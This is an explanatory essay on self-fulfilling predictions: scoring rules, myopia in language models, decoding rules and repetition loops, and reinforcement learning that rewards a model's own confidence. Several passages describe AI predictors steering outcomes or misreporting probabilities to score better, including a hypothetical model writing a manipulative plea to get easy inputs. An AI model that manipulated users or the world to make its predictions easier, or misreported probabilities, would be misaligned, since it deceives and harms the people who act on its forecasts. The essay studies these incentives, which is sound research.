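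The fixed point that retraining reaches depends on the starting forecast, not on which fixed point has the better score. A newspaper that first announces 45 per cent and then keeps updating its forecast to match what happens will drift down to 2 per cent, while one that starts at 55 per cent will drift up to 95 per cent.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier account of the same research, proves that every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike favors the fixed point with lower entropy. A rule that treats them differently can favor one outcome instead. Under one such strictly proper rule, an accurate forecast of p gets an expected score of p². For the bank, that is 0.90 at the 95 per cent fixed point and 0.0004 at 2 per cent, so a predictor choosing by this rule would cause the run even though the 2 per cent fixed point is more certain.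 Under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point between two others never gets the best score.

Heitzig argues that the danger lies in the predictor's choice of what to report, not in its influence, since people consult a forecaster in order to act on the answer. Heitzig proposes reporting a range of probabilities that is fully determined by a rule set in advance, so that the predictor has nothing left to choose.

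### The best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate

So far the predictor has chosen only among forecasts that match the actual probability once they are announced. If it can announce any probability, it can often score better with one that doesn't match. In the bank example, the best report is about 0.7 per cent. The actual chance of a run is then 1.6 per cent, and the expected score is −0.087, compared with −0.098 at the fixed point. The inaccuracy lowers the expected score a little, but making a run less likely raises it by more.

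Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is the normal case. For two outcomes, any strictly proper score can be written as

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p) × (q − p)

where G(p) is the score for an accurate report and g is the slope of G. For the logarithmic score, G(p) is −H(p) and g(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). Substituting q = f(p) and differentiating shows how the score changes as the report changes:

g′(p) × (f(p) − p) + f′(p) × g(p)

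At a fixed point the first term is zero, because f(p) = p. The second term is zero only if a small change in the report has no effect on the outcome (f′(p) = 0) or if G is flat at p (g(p) = 0). For the logarithmic score, G is flat only at p = 0.5. If neither condition holds, the predictor can improve its score by moving away from the fixed point.

Their theorem states this as a probability and covers any number of outcomes. It assumes that the scoring rule is smooth and that f is drawn at random from a family of smooth functions. It also assumes that the joint probability density of f's value and slope at any point is bounded, so no particular combination has a positive chance of occurring. Then, with probability 1, no fixed point that gives every outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 1 is the optimal report. These assumptions exclude the ordinary case where the forecast has no influence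 on the outcome and the accurate report is best.

A separate proof covers cases in which the world dampens the forecast's influence, so that there is only one fixed point. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are still some such cases in which a report other than the fixed point scores better. A predictor may therefore give a different answer even if it has only one self-consistent answer and that answer is harmless.

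The errors are limited if the influence is weak. Under the logarithmic score with two outcomes, the gap between the report and the actual probability is at most about 0.22 times the steepest slope of f. If raising the report by 10 points changes the outcome's probability by at most 2.5 points, the optimal report can be wrong by about 5 points.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five outcomes, a quadratic scoring rule and 1,000 randomly generated influence functions. They dropped 52 of the functions because the search for the optimum took too long. Across the rest, the average distance between the optimal report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. Because the simulations assume an ideal maximizer in a made-up world, they show how large the incentive to misreport can be, but not that any trained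 model responds to it.

Changing the scoring rule only partly helps. With two outcomes, a rule can be designed to keep the optimal report arbitrarily close to accurate. But such rules penalize errors at some probabilities enormously more than the same errors at others, and they still favor one fixed point over another. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence of a given strength.

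### Accuracy on a single prediction

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a predictor can steer the world in this way without long-term plans. The paper calls a model myopic if it makes each output the best possible prediction on its own, without choosing early outputs to make later predictions easier. A myopic model still gets a better score if its prediction causes an outcome that matches it. If it maximizes accuracy and takes its own influence into account, it gains most from a stable and probable fixed point, one whose outcome is "highly overdetermined".

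An outcome is overdetermined if it would happen under many different circumstances. Suppose that a forecast of a bank run has a 99 per cent chance of causing one if many depositors read it, but only a 30 per cent chance if few do, and that the chance of many readers is 80 per cent. The overall probability of a run is then 85.2 per cent, with an entropy of 0.419. Suppose also that the other self-consistent forecast, a 5 per cent chance of a run, is correct however many people read it. Its entropy is lower, at 0.199, so it gets the better score. The predictor doesn't know how many people will read the forecast, so the score favors an outcome that doesn't depend on the number of readers.

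Hubinger and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts stock prices for people who trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a fall, investors sell and the price falls. Even investors who recognize that the forecast is self-fulfilling are better off selling if they expect the others to sell.

This argument depends on the model taking its influence into account, and training on past data doesn't settle whether it will. The model's predictions couldn't change texts that people had already written, so training neither rewarded nor penalized it for using its influence. How it behaves once its predictions can affect outcomes depends on how it generalizes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) likewise suggests that a model trained only on historical data might start to use its influence after deployment, when it knows that it has some.

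Some other training methods do not select a fixed point for its low entropy. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if training repeatedly adjusts the prediction while holding the outcome probabilities fixed, then measures the outcomes again, it can settle only at a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson studied this approach in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. A stop gradient blocks the part of the training signal that would pass through the prediction's effect on the world. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a wide class of methods that learn continuously from new data also converge to stability.

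The pressure can return if developers choose between models by how well they predict after deployment. Suppose two versions of the newspaper's AI serve different cities and have settled at 2 and 95 per cent. Both are accurate, but the first will have the lower average loss, so a developer who keeps it for that reason is unintentionally selecting for certainty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns that choosing among saved versions of a model in this way would create pressure to steer the world, and its proposed design rules this out.

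### Choosing an answer for what follows it

Hubinger and colleagues' myopic model changes the outcome it is currently predicting. A predictor could also choose an output because it makes *later* predictions easier. The researchers note that this is a particular concern when people feed a model's output back into it.

According to a 2019 argument, a system trained only to fill in missing text might come to influence the text it is scored on if its environment is interactive, meaning that its inputs depend on its own earlier outputs or internal states. Ordinary training isn't interactive, because the documents stay the same whatever the model predicts. But suppose engineers ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on articles about the material it names. The system is choosing between pyrite and hematite, and it predicts that articles about pyrite would be confusing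 and articles about hematite would be clear. If it picks the answer that fits best with all the text it predicts it will be trained on, it may name hematite because those articles will be easier to predict.

For example, suppose that the system gives pyrite a probability of 0.6 and hematite 0.4 (these numbers are invented). It divides pyrite's probability evenly among 1,000 possible articles, but hematite's among only 10. Each complete text about pyrite then has a probability of 0.6/1,000 = 0.0006, and each one about hematite has a probability of 0.4/10 = 0.04. A search for the most probable complete text answers "hematite", even though the system considers pyrite more probable. Pure sampling would answer "pyrite" 60 per cent of the time.

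One objection is that the look-ahead involves a mistake in reasoning. If the answer is pyrite, some article about pyrite is certain to follow, so the low probability of each particular article is no evidence against pyrite. The argument's proponent accepted this but replied that a system relying on rough judgments might make the mistake anyway. When it learns that a likely event leads to an unlikely one, it should raise its estimate of the unlikely event, but it might instead lower its estimate of the likely one.

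A further objection is that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's parameters during training, rewards only local accuracy. Suppose a model could write a plea for help that would persuade someone to feed it only zeros, which are trivial to predict. The plea would add 30 nats of loss compared with a sensible prediction, and each zero would reduce the loss by 2 nats compared with ordinary text. After 100 zeros, the model's total loss would be 170 nats lower. But the usual training compares each prediction only with the token that actually came next. It makes the plea less probable because the plea was a bad prediction, and the easy zeros that followed don't offset this.

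The proponent replied that the behavior might still arise as a side effect. Predicting the next word well often requires guessing what comes later, since even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the following word. A model that has learned to anticipate later text might combine that ability with what it has learned about how people use its answers. This is possible, but the proponent offered it explicitly as speculation, without an experiment. The objection about gradient descent is a strong one against the idea that next-token training directly rewards such behavior, but it doesn't apply to a decoding rule that compares whole texts after training. One critic of the argument mentioned GPT-2's degenerate output under likelihood maximization as a somewhat similar case.

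## How far a looping language model resembles such a predictor

The comparison between looping text and a predictor that favors easy outcomes dates from 2019. In the discussion of the pyrite and hematite example, a critic recommended sampling an answer from the system's distribution over texts instead of outputting the most probable one. The critic cited a related result from GPT-2, whose output degenerated when decoding maximized likelihood and improved with sampling. The critic thought both problems came from neglecting the parts of the distribution where many continuations share the probability. But the critic added that the most straightforward ways of training models and generating text don't reward manipulative predictions, and that such predictions didn't seem to occur in the systems of the time.

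A looping model matches the predictor described in the previous section only if its outputs become its inputs, those outputs are chosen because they are predictable, the predictor itself chooses them, and there is an outcome that the prediction can get right or wrong.

### Outputs that become inputs

This part of the comparison holds, since each generated token is added to the input for the next prediction. The feedback is also stronger than in most forecasting examples. A newspaper's forecast is only one of many things that affect a bank, but in a long, uninterrupted answer, everything after the prompt comes from the model and its decoding rule.

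Feedback changes a forecaster's parameters when it retrains after each outcome, but a language model's parameters stay fixed during generation and only the text grows. This may make little difference to the next prediction, because a model's probabilities depend on both its parameters and the text, and a few copies of a sentence can raise a token's probability from below one half to nearly one. But the next prompt goes to the same model as before, so a loop has no effect beyond its own text unless someone later trains a model on it.

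### Which rules favor a predictable future

Suppose a text has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely tokens can follow A, but only one can follow B. Each of the ten texts starting with A then has a likelihood of 0.06, and the one text starting with B has a likelihood of 0.4.

Greedy decoding picks A because it compares only the probabilities of the first token, 0.6 and 0.4. A search for the most probable text picks B, although B is the less likely first token, because what follows B is certain. Beam search with a width of two is enough to find it.

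The log-likelihood of the best text that starts with a given token is

ln P(first token) − (surprise of its most probable continuation)

When all the continuations are equally likely, that surprise equals their entropy. A scores −0.51 − 2.30 = −2.81, and B scores −0.92 − 0 = −0.92. The search therefore penalizes options with uncertain continuations, much as the log score favors the fixed point with the lowest entropy. A would need a probability above 10/11 (about 0.91) to outscore B.

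Other rules fall between these two:

| Decoding rule | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature of 0.5 on each token | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Pure sampling | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Temperature of 0.5 on whole texts | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Fourth power of whole-text probabilities | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Search for the most probable text | 0 | 1 |

Lowering the temperature on individual tokens moves the choice in the opposite direction from lowering it on whole texts. Karan and Du make the same observation about the method they used to improve accuracy in mathematics. Sharpening whole texts favors tokens with a few likely continuations, while a low temperature on each token favors tokens with many unlikely ones. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains that a per-token temperature cannot account for how a token affects the likelihood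 of later ones. It also finds that existing methods sample inaccurately from sharpened whole-text distributions when given realistic amounts of computation. These methods may therefore look ahead less effectively in practice than the table implies.

By this test, greedy decoding doesn't favor words that make later text easier to predict, yet it produced far more loops in GPT-2 than beam search did. Loops therefore don't require a decoding rule that looks ahead, though the gap is partly because the beam search passages were shorter.

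Greedy decoding may still favor predictable futures indirectly, if probable tokens tend to lead to predictable contexts. There is some support for this, since sentences with a higher initial probability gain probability faster when they repeat. But that tendency comes from how models respond to text. Greedy decoding itself ignores what follows a token, so in the example it would take A even if B began an endless refrain that a search would choose.

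### Training gives no credit for an easy future

The model and its probabilities are the same in every row of the table, and the decoding rule makes the choice. A predictor that chose easy outcomes would instead assign B a higher probability than it should, so even pure sampling would produce B too often.

Ordinary training penalizes this. Suppose 60 per cent of the training texts start with A, and a model raises its probability for B from 0.4 to 0.9. Its average loss on the first token rises from 0.67 to 1.42. Its average loss on the second token stays at 0.6 × ln 10 = 1.38, because teacher forcing supplies the real first token, which is still A in 60 per cent of the texts. The total rises from 2.05 to 2.81.

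If the model wrote the texts on which it was scored, the same change would pay off. With q as its probability for B, its average loss would be

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + (1 − q) ln 10

This is again 2.05 at q = 0.4, but it falls to 0.56 at q = 0.9 and to zero at q = 1. The model would do best by always writing B. Training that rewards a model's confidence in its own output can create this incentive, but teacher forcing doesn't.

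*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (Byrnes, 2021) calls ordinary training "postdictive" because the answer is already fixed when the model guesses it. Such training therefore gives the model no incentive to manipulate the world. A forecast that a train will arrive early is different, because the train has not yet arrived when the forecaster answers. A forecaster trained on such cases can learn to make self-fulfilling predictions.

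Byrnes also argues that whether a model learns to alter its own training signal depends on how it is trained. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing adjustments to a model, follows only the calculations that the programmers intended. If a model's behavior happened to alter the training signal through some side effect of the hardware, backpropagation wouldn't trace the benefit back to that behavior, and training would be as likely to remove it as to strengthen it. Trial and error would strengthen it, because that method keeps whatever scores well. Many current chatbots have also gone through reinforcement learning, which does reward whatever scores well.

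Training on past data can still go wrong if the model's earlier predictions affected the data. In Byrnes's example, a model predicts stock prices while people secretly monitor its predictions. When it predicts a rise, they buy the stock, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing. To use invented figures, suppose the price rises on half of the days when they don't buy the stock and on 90 per cent of the days when they do. Nine in ten of the rises the model predicts will then happen, but only half of the falls. The model will gradually stop predicting falls, and its predictions of a rise will keep coming true.

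Nobody in this example selected the model for causing predictable outcomes. The drift arose because people acted on only one kind of guess and the data didn't show what they had done. Byrnes suggests telling the model about the purchases so it can learn the real reason for the rises. A similar problem arises for language models when unlabeled model-written text enters later training data.

Byrnes, who proposed the 2019 argument about pyrite and hematite, also became less worried about the reasoning error behind it. By 2021 Byrnes saw it as one of many errors that a system would make early in training and then learn to correct. This later view concerns a model that is one part of a larger system, for which Byrnes no longer needed a strict guarantee against manipulation.

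Putting all the responsibility on the decoding rule is open to objection, because the boundary between the rule and the model is partly a convention. A comment on *Steering Behaviour: Testing for (Non-)Myopia in Language Models* makes the related point that beam search would remove most of a model's short-sightedness within a sentence but would hardly seem to make it more dangerous. If "the predictor" means the model and a search together, then it does choose text for its predictable future, and part of the comparison holds. But that preference comes from someone's choice of a search that maximizes likelihood, not from training, and they can remove it by sampling instead.

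### Planning ahead without making the future easier

A model might still learn to choose tokens for their consequences as a side effect of learning to predict. Researchers discuss this possibility by asking whether language models are "myopic". The word can mean that a model fails to take later text into account, aims only for accuracy in its next prediction, or ignores the effects of its own outputs. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates these three meanings and argues that ordinary training produces only the last kind of myopia.

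Anticipating later text helps a model predict the next token, as in the choice between "a" and "an". One commenter on *Steering Behaviour* tested that choice in GPT-3 with descriptions of zoo animals. GPT-3 preferred "a" when the animal was a tiger, but was split almost evenly, 55 to 45, when it was an orangutan, apparently because people write both "a orangutan" and "an orangutan". The prompts also differed in other words, so this is only an illustration. The *Steering Behaviour* team replied that such planning is compatible with myopia in the sense that concerned them, because the model anticipates the noun to predict the article and doesn't sacrifice accuracy on the article to make the noun easier to predict.

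Training can also shape a transformer's calculations at one position to improve predictions at later positions, because attention makes those calculations available there. A comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses a small model to show why this differs from steering. One component, f, reads an input x. A second, g₁, uses f's output to predict z₁. A third, g₂, predicts z₂ from f's output and the real z₁, rather than g₁'s prediction. If f is too small to support both predictions well, training may reduce accuracy on z₁ to improve accuracy on z₂.

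Suppose z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, and hard to predict when z₁ is 1. Training doesn't push g₁ to predict 0 more often, because g₂ will receive the real z₁ whatever g₁ predicts. Training may divide the model's capacity between the two predictions, but it doesn't reward changing which case comes up. That would be different if g₂ received g₁'s output during training and the adjustments could flow back through that output.

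Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much of this preparation takes place. They trained one 124-million-parameter GPT-2 normally and another so that errors at later positions could not shape the calculations at earlier ones. This change should make the model much worse if it normally computes information specifically for later tokens, but should do little harm if calculations for the next token also happen to be useful later, which the paper calls the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

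| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Later errors can't shape earlier calculations | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The second model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of drawing on earlier positions, so deliberate preparation mattered little in GPT-2. Transformers can learn to prepare, however. On an artificial task that was nearly impossible without preparation, ordinary training succeeded where restricted training failed. In tests with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, preparation also mattered more in larger models.

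*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) later found a larger effect in very small models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 under ordinary training and 3.29 under the restriction. The restricted models learned simple grammar about equally well but were worse at predicting the stories. But in Gemma 2, the internal features that mainly served later positions were less useful than other features for predicting upcoming tokens. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that breadcrumbs explain why researchers can read future tokens from a model's internal state.

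Direct searches for plans have given mixed results. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a plan must cause a particular later word and shape the text before it so that the word fits. In Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, they found internal features for a word such as "accountant" that made the model write "an" first. This ability grew with model size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

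*Where's the Plan?* (2026) shows that information can be present in a model without affecting its output, which is a reason for caution about such findings. At the line break between two rhyming lines, many open models already contain information about the coming rhyme, but all the Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters and all the Llama-3 models up to 70 billion still relied on the last word of the first line instead. How far ahead a model computes also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's calculations related mostly to the next few tokens when it generated text from a formal grammar, but extended further when it had to find a path.

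All of this concerns whether models plan, which is separate from whether they favor tokens that make later text easier to predict. In the two-token example, a model with perfect foresight that is optimized for accuracy still gives B a probability of 0.4, even though the text after B is certain and the text after A isn't. Another commenter on *Steering Behaviour* argued that this follows from the usual loss. The loss is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities at each step, and their product is the true probability of the pair. Minimizing the loss over both tokens therefore gives the same first prediction as minimizing it over the first token alone.

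Tests for such a preference have so far been inconclusive. The *Steering Behaviour* experiment used more than 1,000 prompts that asked models to choose between two answers with equal probability. In many prompts, one answer was toxic or false, and the model could answer with just a neutral letter, A or B. Three of four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had tuned on examples of good answers, avoided the letter of the bad answer, while the original GPT-3 models gave the two letters more nearly equal probability. The tuned models may have anticipated the toxic words, as the researchers first thought, but the researchers then realized that the models could just as well have avoided a letter because it stood next to toxic words in the prompt.

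A commenter suggested a more direct test, which applies the two-token example to trained models. It uses tokens that are rare in the training text but are followed by very predictable text. If a model gave these tokens a higher probability than their real frequency, but didn't do so for equally rare tokens with unpredictable continuations, that would be evidence that it favors tokens that make later text easier to predict.

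*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes a game in which a system plays against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it at the next step, so a system that ignores the later effects of its actions shouldn't cooperate. Some learning methods designed to consider only the immediate reward have failed this test, so intending to train a short-sighted system is not enough. The test is harder to apply to a language model, which may cooperate because it is imitating people who plan. Describing the game in a prompt would also make the result depend on the wording. The paper recommends briefly training the model on the game instead, but reports no results for language models.

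The argument about teacher forcing is well supported in theory, but nobody has confirmed by experiment that trained models have no preference for tokens that make later text easier to predict. The argument also applies less clearly to chatbots after reinforcement learning. When a single reward depends on a complete answer, training can favor an early token because of what it led to. But the reward usually measures approval or correctness, so making later text easier to predict increases the reward only if it helps with those.

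### Nothing outside the text to be right about

A forecast of a bank run concerns an event separate from the forecast itself, so anyone can compare the announced probability with whether depositors withdrew their money. When a language model generates text, the only "outcome" of its prediction is the token that the decoding rule picks.

With pure sampling, every model accurately predicts its own output, because the rule picks each token with the probability the model gives it. In the notation of the previous section, f(p) = p for every p, so every forecast is a fixed point. Even a badly trained model that gives otters a 90% probability of being the cause of a ferry delay will name otters as the cause 90% of the time.

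A predictor that chose the best-scoring of all these fixed points would choose one with zero entropy, which could be an endless loop. Pure sampling makes no such choice. It doesn't score the finished text or compare one set of probabilities with another.

Greedy decoding breaks the match between a model's predictions and outcomes. If a token's probability is 0.40 and each alternative has less, greedy decoding picks that token every time, so its actual chance of appearing is 1 and the model is badly miscalibrated. Once a loop has raised the token's probability to 0.999, the prediction is almost exactly right. Under greedy decoding, predictions can match outcomes exactly only when the model is certain, and a loop brings it close to certainty.

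The most striking resemblance to a self-fulfilling forecast is that a guess that was more likely wrong than right becomes nearly certain, and the process that produced it then confirms it indefinitely. But the model gets no feedback that its 40 per cent prediction came true. The probability rises because the text now contains repetitions, not because of the mismatch between the predicted probability and how often greedy decoding picks the token. If the text kept changing, greedy decoding could keep picking 40 per cent tokens indefinitely, and the model would stay miscalibrated.

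Someone might object that there is a real outcome, namely what a person would have written. The model's probabilities are supposed to describe human text, and by that standard a loop is a failed prediction, since people hardly ever repeat one sentence fifty times. A loop fulfills its own prediction only when compared with the generated text. It matches that text because the decoding rule produced the text from the prediction.

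In some uses of language models, the output does lead to real outcomes, such as a user's reply, a program running or failing, or a later model training on the text. In a long conversation, a model might be able to make a user's next message more predictable by asking only yes-or-no questions. A model that repeats a sentence until it reaches the token limit is not influencing replies in this way, because no reply arrives until it stops.

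### The same feedback can make text less predictable

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) reports that long samples become less predictable as they grow, the opposite of what would be expected if feedback alone drove text toward certainty. The paper calls a model calibrated if the entropy of its own output equals its average surprisal on human text. A model can fail this standard, even though its probabilities are always accurate for its own samples.

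Researchers tested 19 models without instruction tuning from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 examples of Wikipedia articles, stories or programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens by pure sampling. On human text, the average surprise per token stayed about level or fell slightly through the text. In the models' own samples, the entropy per token started near that level and kept rising.

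Larger models weren't much better on the two kinds of prose. The calibration error was proportional to roughly the −0.05 power of model size, so a model ten times as large had an error about 11 per cent smaller. For programs the power was about −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size about halved the error.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of learning. It memorizes m tokens from a distribution in which the token of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. It then samples from what it has seen. If it ever picks a token that it saw only once, the text derails, and every later token comes from a distribution with high entropy. For large m, the chance of picking such a token at each step is proportional to

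m^(1/α − 1)

When α is close to 1, as it is for ordinary prose, this chance barely falls with more data, because there are always other rare tokens left to find. For the programs, α was 1.5, which gives a power of −0.33, close to the measured value. The match is suggestive at best, since there are only three datasets.

Pure sampling and greedy decoding both feed each output back into the next input, but they select different kinds of token. Pure sampling occasionally picks an unlikely token, and the unfamiliar context that results makes later predictions less certain. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, which can lead back to a familiar context and more certain predictions. Cao and colleagues tested a setting between these extremes and found that a moderately lower temperature brought the average entropy back to the human level, with about the same temperature working for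 models of different sizes. It also raised the loss on human text, which they treat as reduced diversity.

A few samples may loop even while average entropy rises, and some instruction-tuned models still loop under pure sampling. Instruction tuning also lowered entropy in these experiments, and in the largest tuned models entropy fell below the human level. The size of this effect varied between model families. Drift toward incoherence may therefore no longer be the typical danger for tuned models, but this change is due to tuning rather than the feedback.

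Like Ahmed and Singh, Cao and colleagues propose a rule that explicitly takes the predictability of later text into account. It gives each candidate token a weight of

exp[(1 + α) × ln(its probability) − α × (entropy of the text after it)]

where α is now an adjustable strength, and the entropy is that of text written under the adjusted rule. In the two-token example, α = 1 gives A a weight of 0.6² / 10 = 0.036 and B a weight of 0.4² = 0.16. B's chance is then 0.82, the same as with a temperature of 0.5 on whole texts.

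Such a rule resembles a predictor that steers toward easy outcomes more closely than greedy decoding does, but its purpose is to improve the text. It avoids collapse because the researchers choose the α whose adjusted probabilities best predict human writing. If the original probabilities in the example were already correct, the best α would be zero and B would stay at 0.4. The researchers prove that, with sufficiently accurate estimates of future entropy, the method can calibrate a model without increasing its loss on human text. The exact procedure is impractical because it needs a separate estimator for every step and every candidate token. Still, the result means that a preference for predictable continuations need not lead to repetition if its strength is fitted to human text.

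### Repetition mistaken for evidence

Another account of loops does not assume a preference for predictable text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the "self-delusion" that results when a model treats its own outputs as if someone better informed had produced them.

In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model acts without that knowledge, it picks each box half the time, which is reasonable. But in its training data, the chosen box always contained the prize. So once it picks a box, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is still one half.

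The error lies in how the model updates its beliefs. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. Someone who watches an expert should use

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor, P(a | θ), makes the expert's choice evidence about θ. If the model made the choice itself without knowing θ, the choice is not evidence about θ, and this factor should drop out. Statisticians call such a choice an intervention. The model can still learn about θ from what happens next.

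A second example shows how this leads to repetition. There are five levers, and the best one pays out with probability 0.75, each of the others with 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. Compared with any one of the other levers, the odds that lever 3 is best change by a factor of

(0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 6 × 1/3 = 2

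The failure should have cut the odds that lever 3 is the best to a third of what they were. The odds double instead, because the model also treats its own pull as expert advice. If all the levers start with equal chances, five failures in a row would raise the probability it assigns to lever 3 being the best to 89 per cent.

In one run that Ortega and colleagues show, the model pulls lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and wins only 5 times, although lever 1 is the best. The stated probabilities would not normally produce this much repetition, since even a model certain that lever 3 is the best should pull it only 60 per cent of the time. But the arithmetic supports the general result. When the model treats its pulls as interventions, it tries more levers and settles mostly on lever 1.

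For a looping text, the hidden fact is the kind of document it is, and the repetitions are the misleading clue. In the graph task with one looping walk in every thousand training examples, each round trip multiplied the odds of a looping walk by 4.76. If greedy decoding would have made the same round trip in either kind of walk, the correct factor is 1, and the chance of a looping walk should stay at 0.1 per cent after any number of round trips.

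Pure sampling doesn't produce this bias on average. About 79 per cent of sampled walks fail to make the first round trip, which rules out a looping walk. For the other 21 per cent, the chance of a looping walk rises to about 0.47 per cent. The average over all walks is still 0.1 per cent, and it stays the same after every further step. A model that samples without outside input can safely treat its earlier words as evidence, because its samples include each kind of document at the right rate. Greedy decoding breaks this balance by making the same choice every time. Sampling also goes wrong when there is a fact outside the text, such as the location of a prize or the items on a menu.

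This account explains some things that the comparison with a score-seeking predictor leaves open. It predicts that repetition will raise the model's confidence even when a researcher typed the copies, as experiments with prepared text have found. It can also explain growing uncertainty. After an odd word in a sampled text, the model may predict as if the whole document were odd, and its uncertainty should then increase, as it did in the samples that Cao and colleagues studied. They attribute the increase to unfamiliar contexts instead, and their measurements don't separate the two explanations.

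Ortega and colleagues support their claim about language models with argument and an imagined conversation, not an experiment on a language model. Their account also doesn't explain how a loop starts. In the graph task, a model that stopped treating its own steps as evidence would still assign a probability of 0.30 to the step back and 0.14 to each arm. Greedy decoding would keep looping, though the loop's probability would never approach 1, and sampling could leave the loop at its ordinary rate.

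Teaching a model to tell its own words from other people's is difficult. Ortega and colleagues' method lets the model act, asks an expert what the right action would have been, and trains the model on the expert's answer while keeping the model's own action in the record. Recorded text doesn't contain those answers, because once the model writes something the original author didn't, the rest of the document no longer shows what the author would have written next. Ortega and colleagues describe learning the distinction from recordings alone as an open problem.

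## Models trained to raise their own confidence

Some forms of reinforcement learning reward a model for making later text easy to predict, which teacher forcing does not. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the answer receives a score, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. In 2025 several research groups used the model's own certainty as the score, which let them train on problems without knowing the correct answers.

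### Rewarding certainty

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward low entropy. For an answer of T tokens,

reward = −(1/T) × (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T)

where H₁ is the entropy of the model's distribution at the first token, and so on. The highest possible reward is zero, when every token is certain. Under pure sampling, negative entropy is also the model's expected log score on its own text, the quantity that favors the most certain self-fulfilling forecast.

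The earlier two-token example shows how training pushes a model in that direction. A has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while B has a probability of 0.4 and only one. The entropy at the first token is 0.67 in both cases. At the second token it is 2.30 after A and zero after B, so texts that start with A get a reward of −1.49 and texts that start with B get −0.34. The usual training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes

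advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of six A texts and four B texts, each A text has an advantage of −0.82 and each B text has an advantage of +1.22. Training then raises the probability of every token in the B texts, including the first token, which becomes more likely because of the text that followed it.

Not every method of lowering entropy does this. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning alongside a direct method, which samples text and then adjusts the model to lower the entropy at each position. The direct method ignores how the choice of an early token affects the entropy at later positions. In the example, it would raise the probability of A, since that is the quickest way to make the first token more certain. The difference between the direct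 method and reinforcement learning resembles the difference between applying a low temperature to single tokens and applying it to whole texts.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a different measure of confidence, called self-certainty:

self-certainty = −(1/(T × V)) × Σ ln(V × p)

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, and the sum runs over the probability p of every vocabulary entry at every position. Entropy depends mostly on the probable tokens, but self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight. If the probability of nearly every token fell from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵, self-certainty would rise by almost 14, while entropy would hardly change.

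### Early gains in mathematics and code

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They compared self-certainty with an ordinary reward for correct answers, using two mathematics tests and two tests of programming:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
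| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well in mathematics and better in programming, which neither model had been trained on. It also reduced repetition in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Before training, that model often answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense and solved none of the LiveCodeBench problems; afterwards it solved 9.9 per cent of them.

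Agarwal and colleagues used 60,000 mathematics and programming prompts without answers. On models with 7 billion parameters, their entropy reward matched or beat training with correct answers on most tests. The gains were smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, and there were none on a task about individual people's values, where confidence is a poor guide to quality. The direct method also did well, beating reinforcement learning with correct answers on two of the tests. So at least some of the early gains don't require steering towards predictable text.

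Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with Prabhudesai and colleagues' entropy reward, improved from 11.0 to 27.0 per cent on the 30 AIME problems of 2024 and from 76.2 to 82.3 per cent on MATH500. For most tests, however, the model trained on the test questions themselves, though without the answers. GSM8K was the exception, with separate training questions. On that test, one of six models gained 11 points and the other five gained about one point or less, though most of those had little room to improve.

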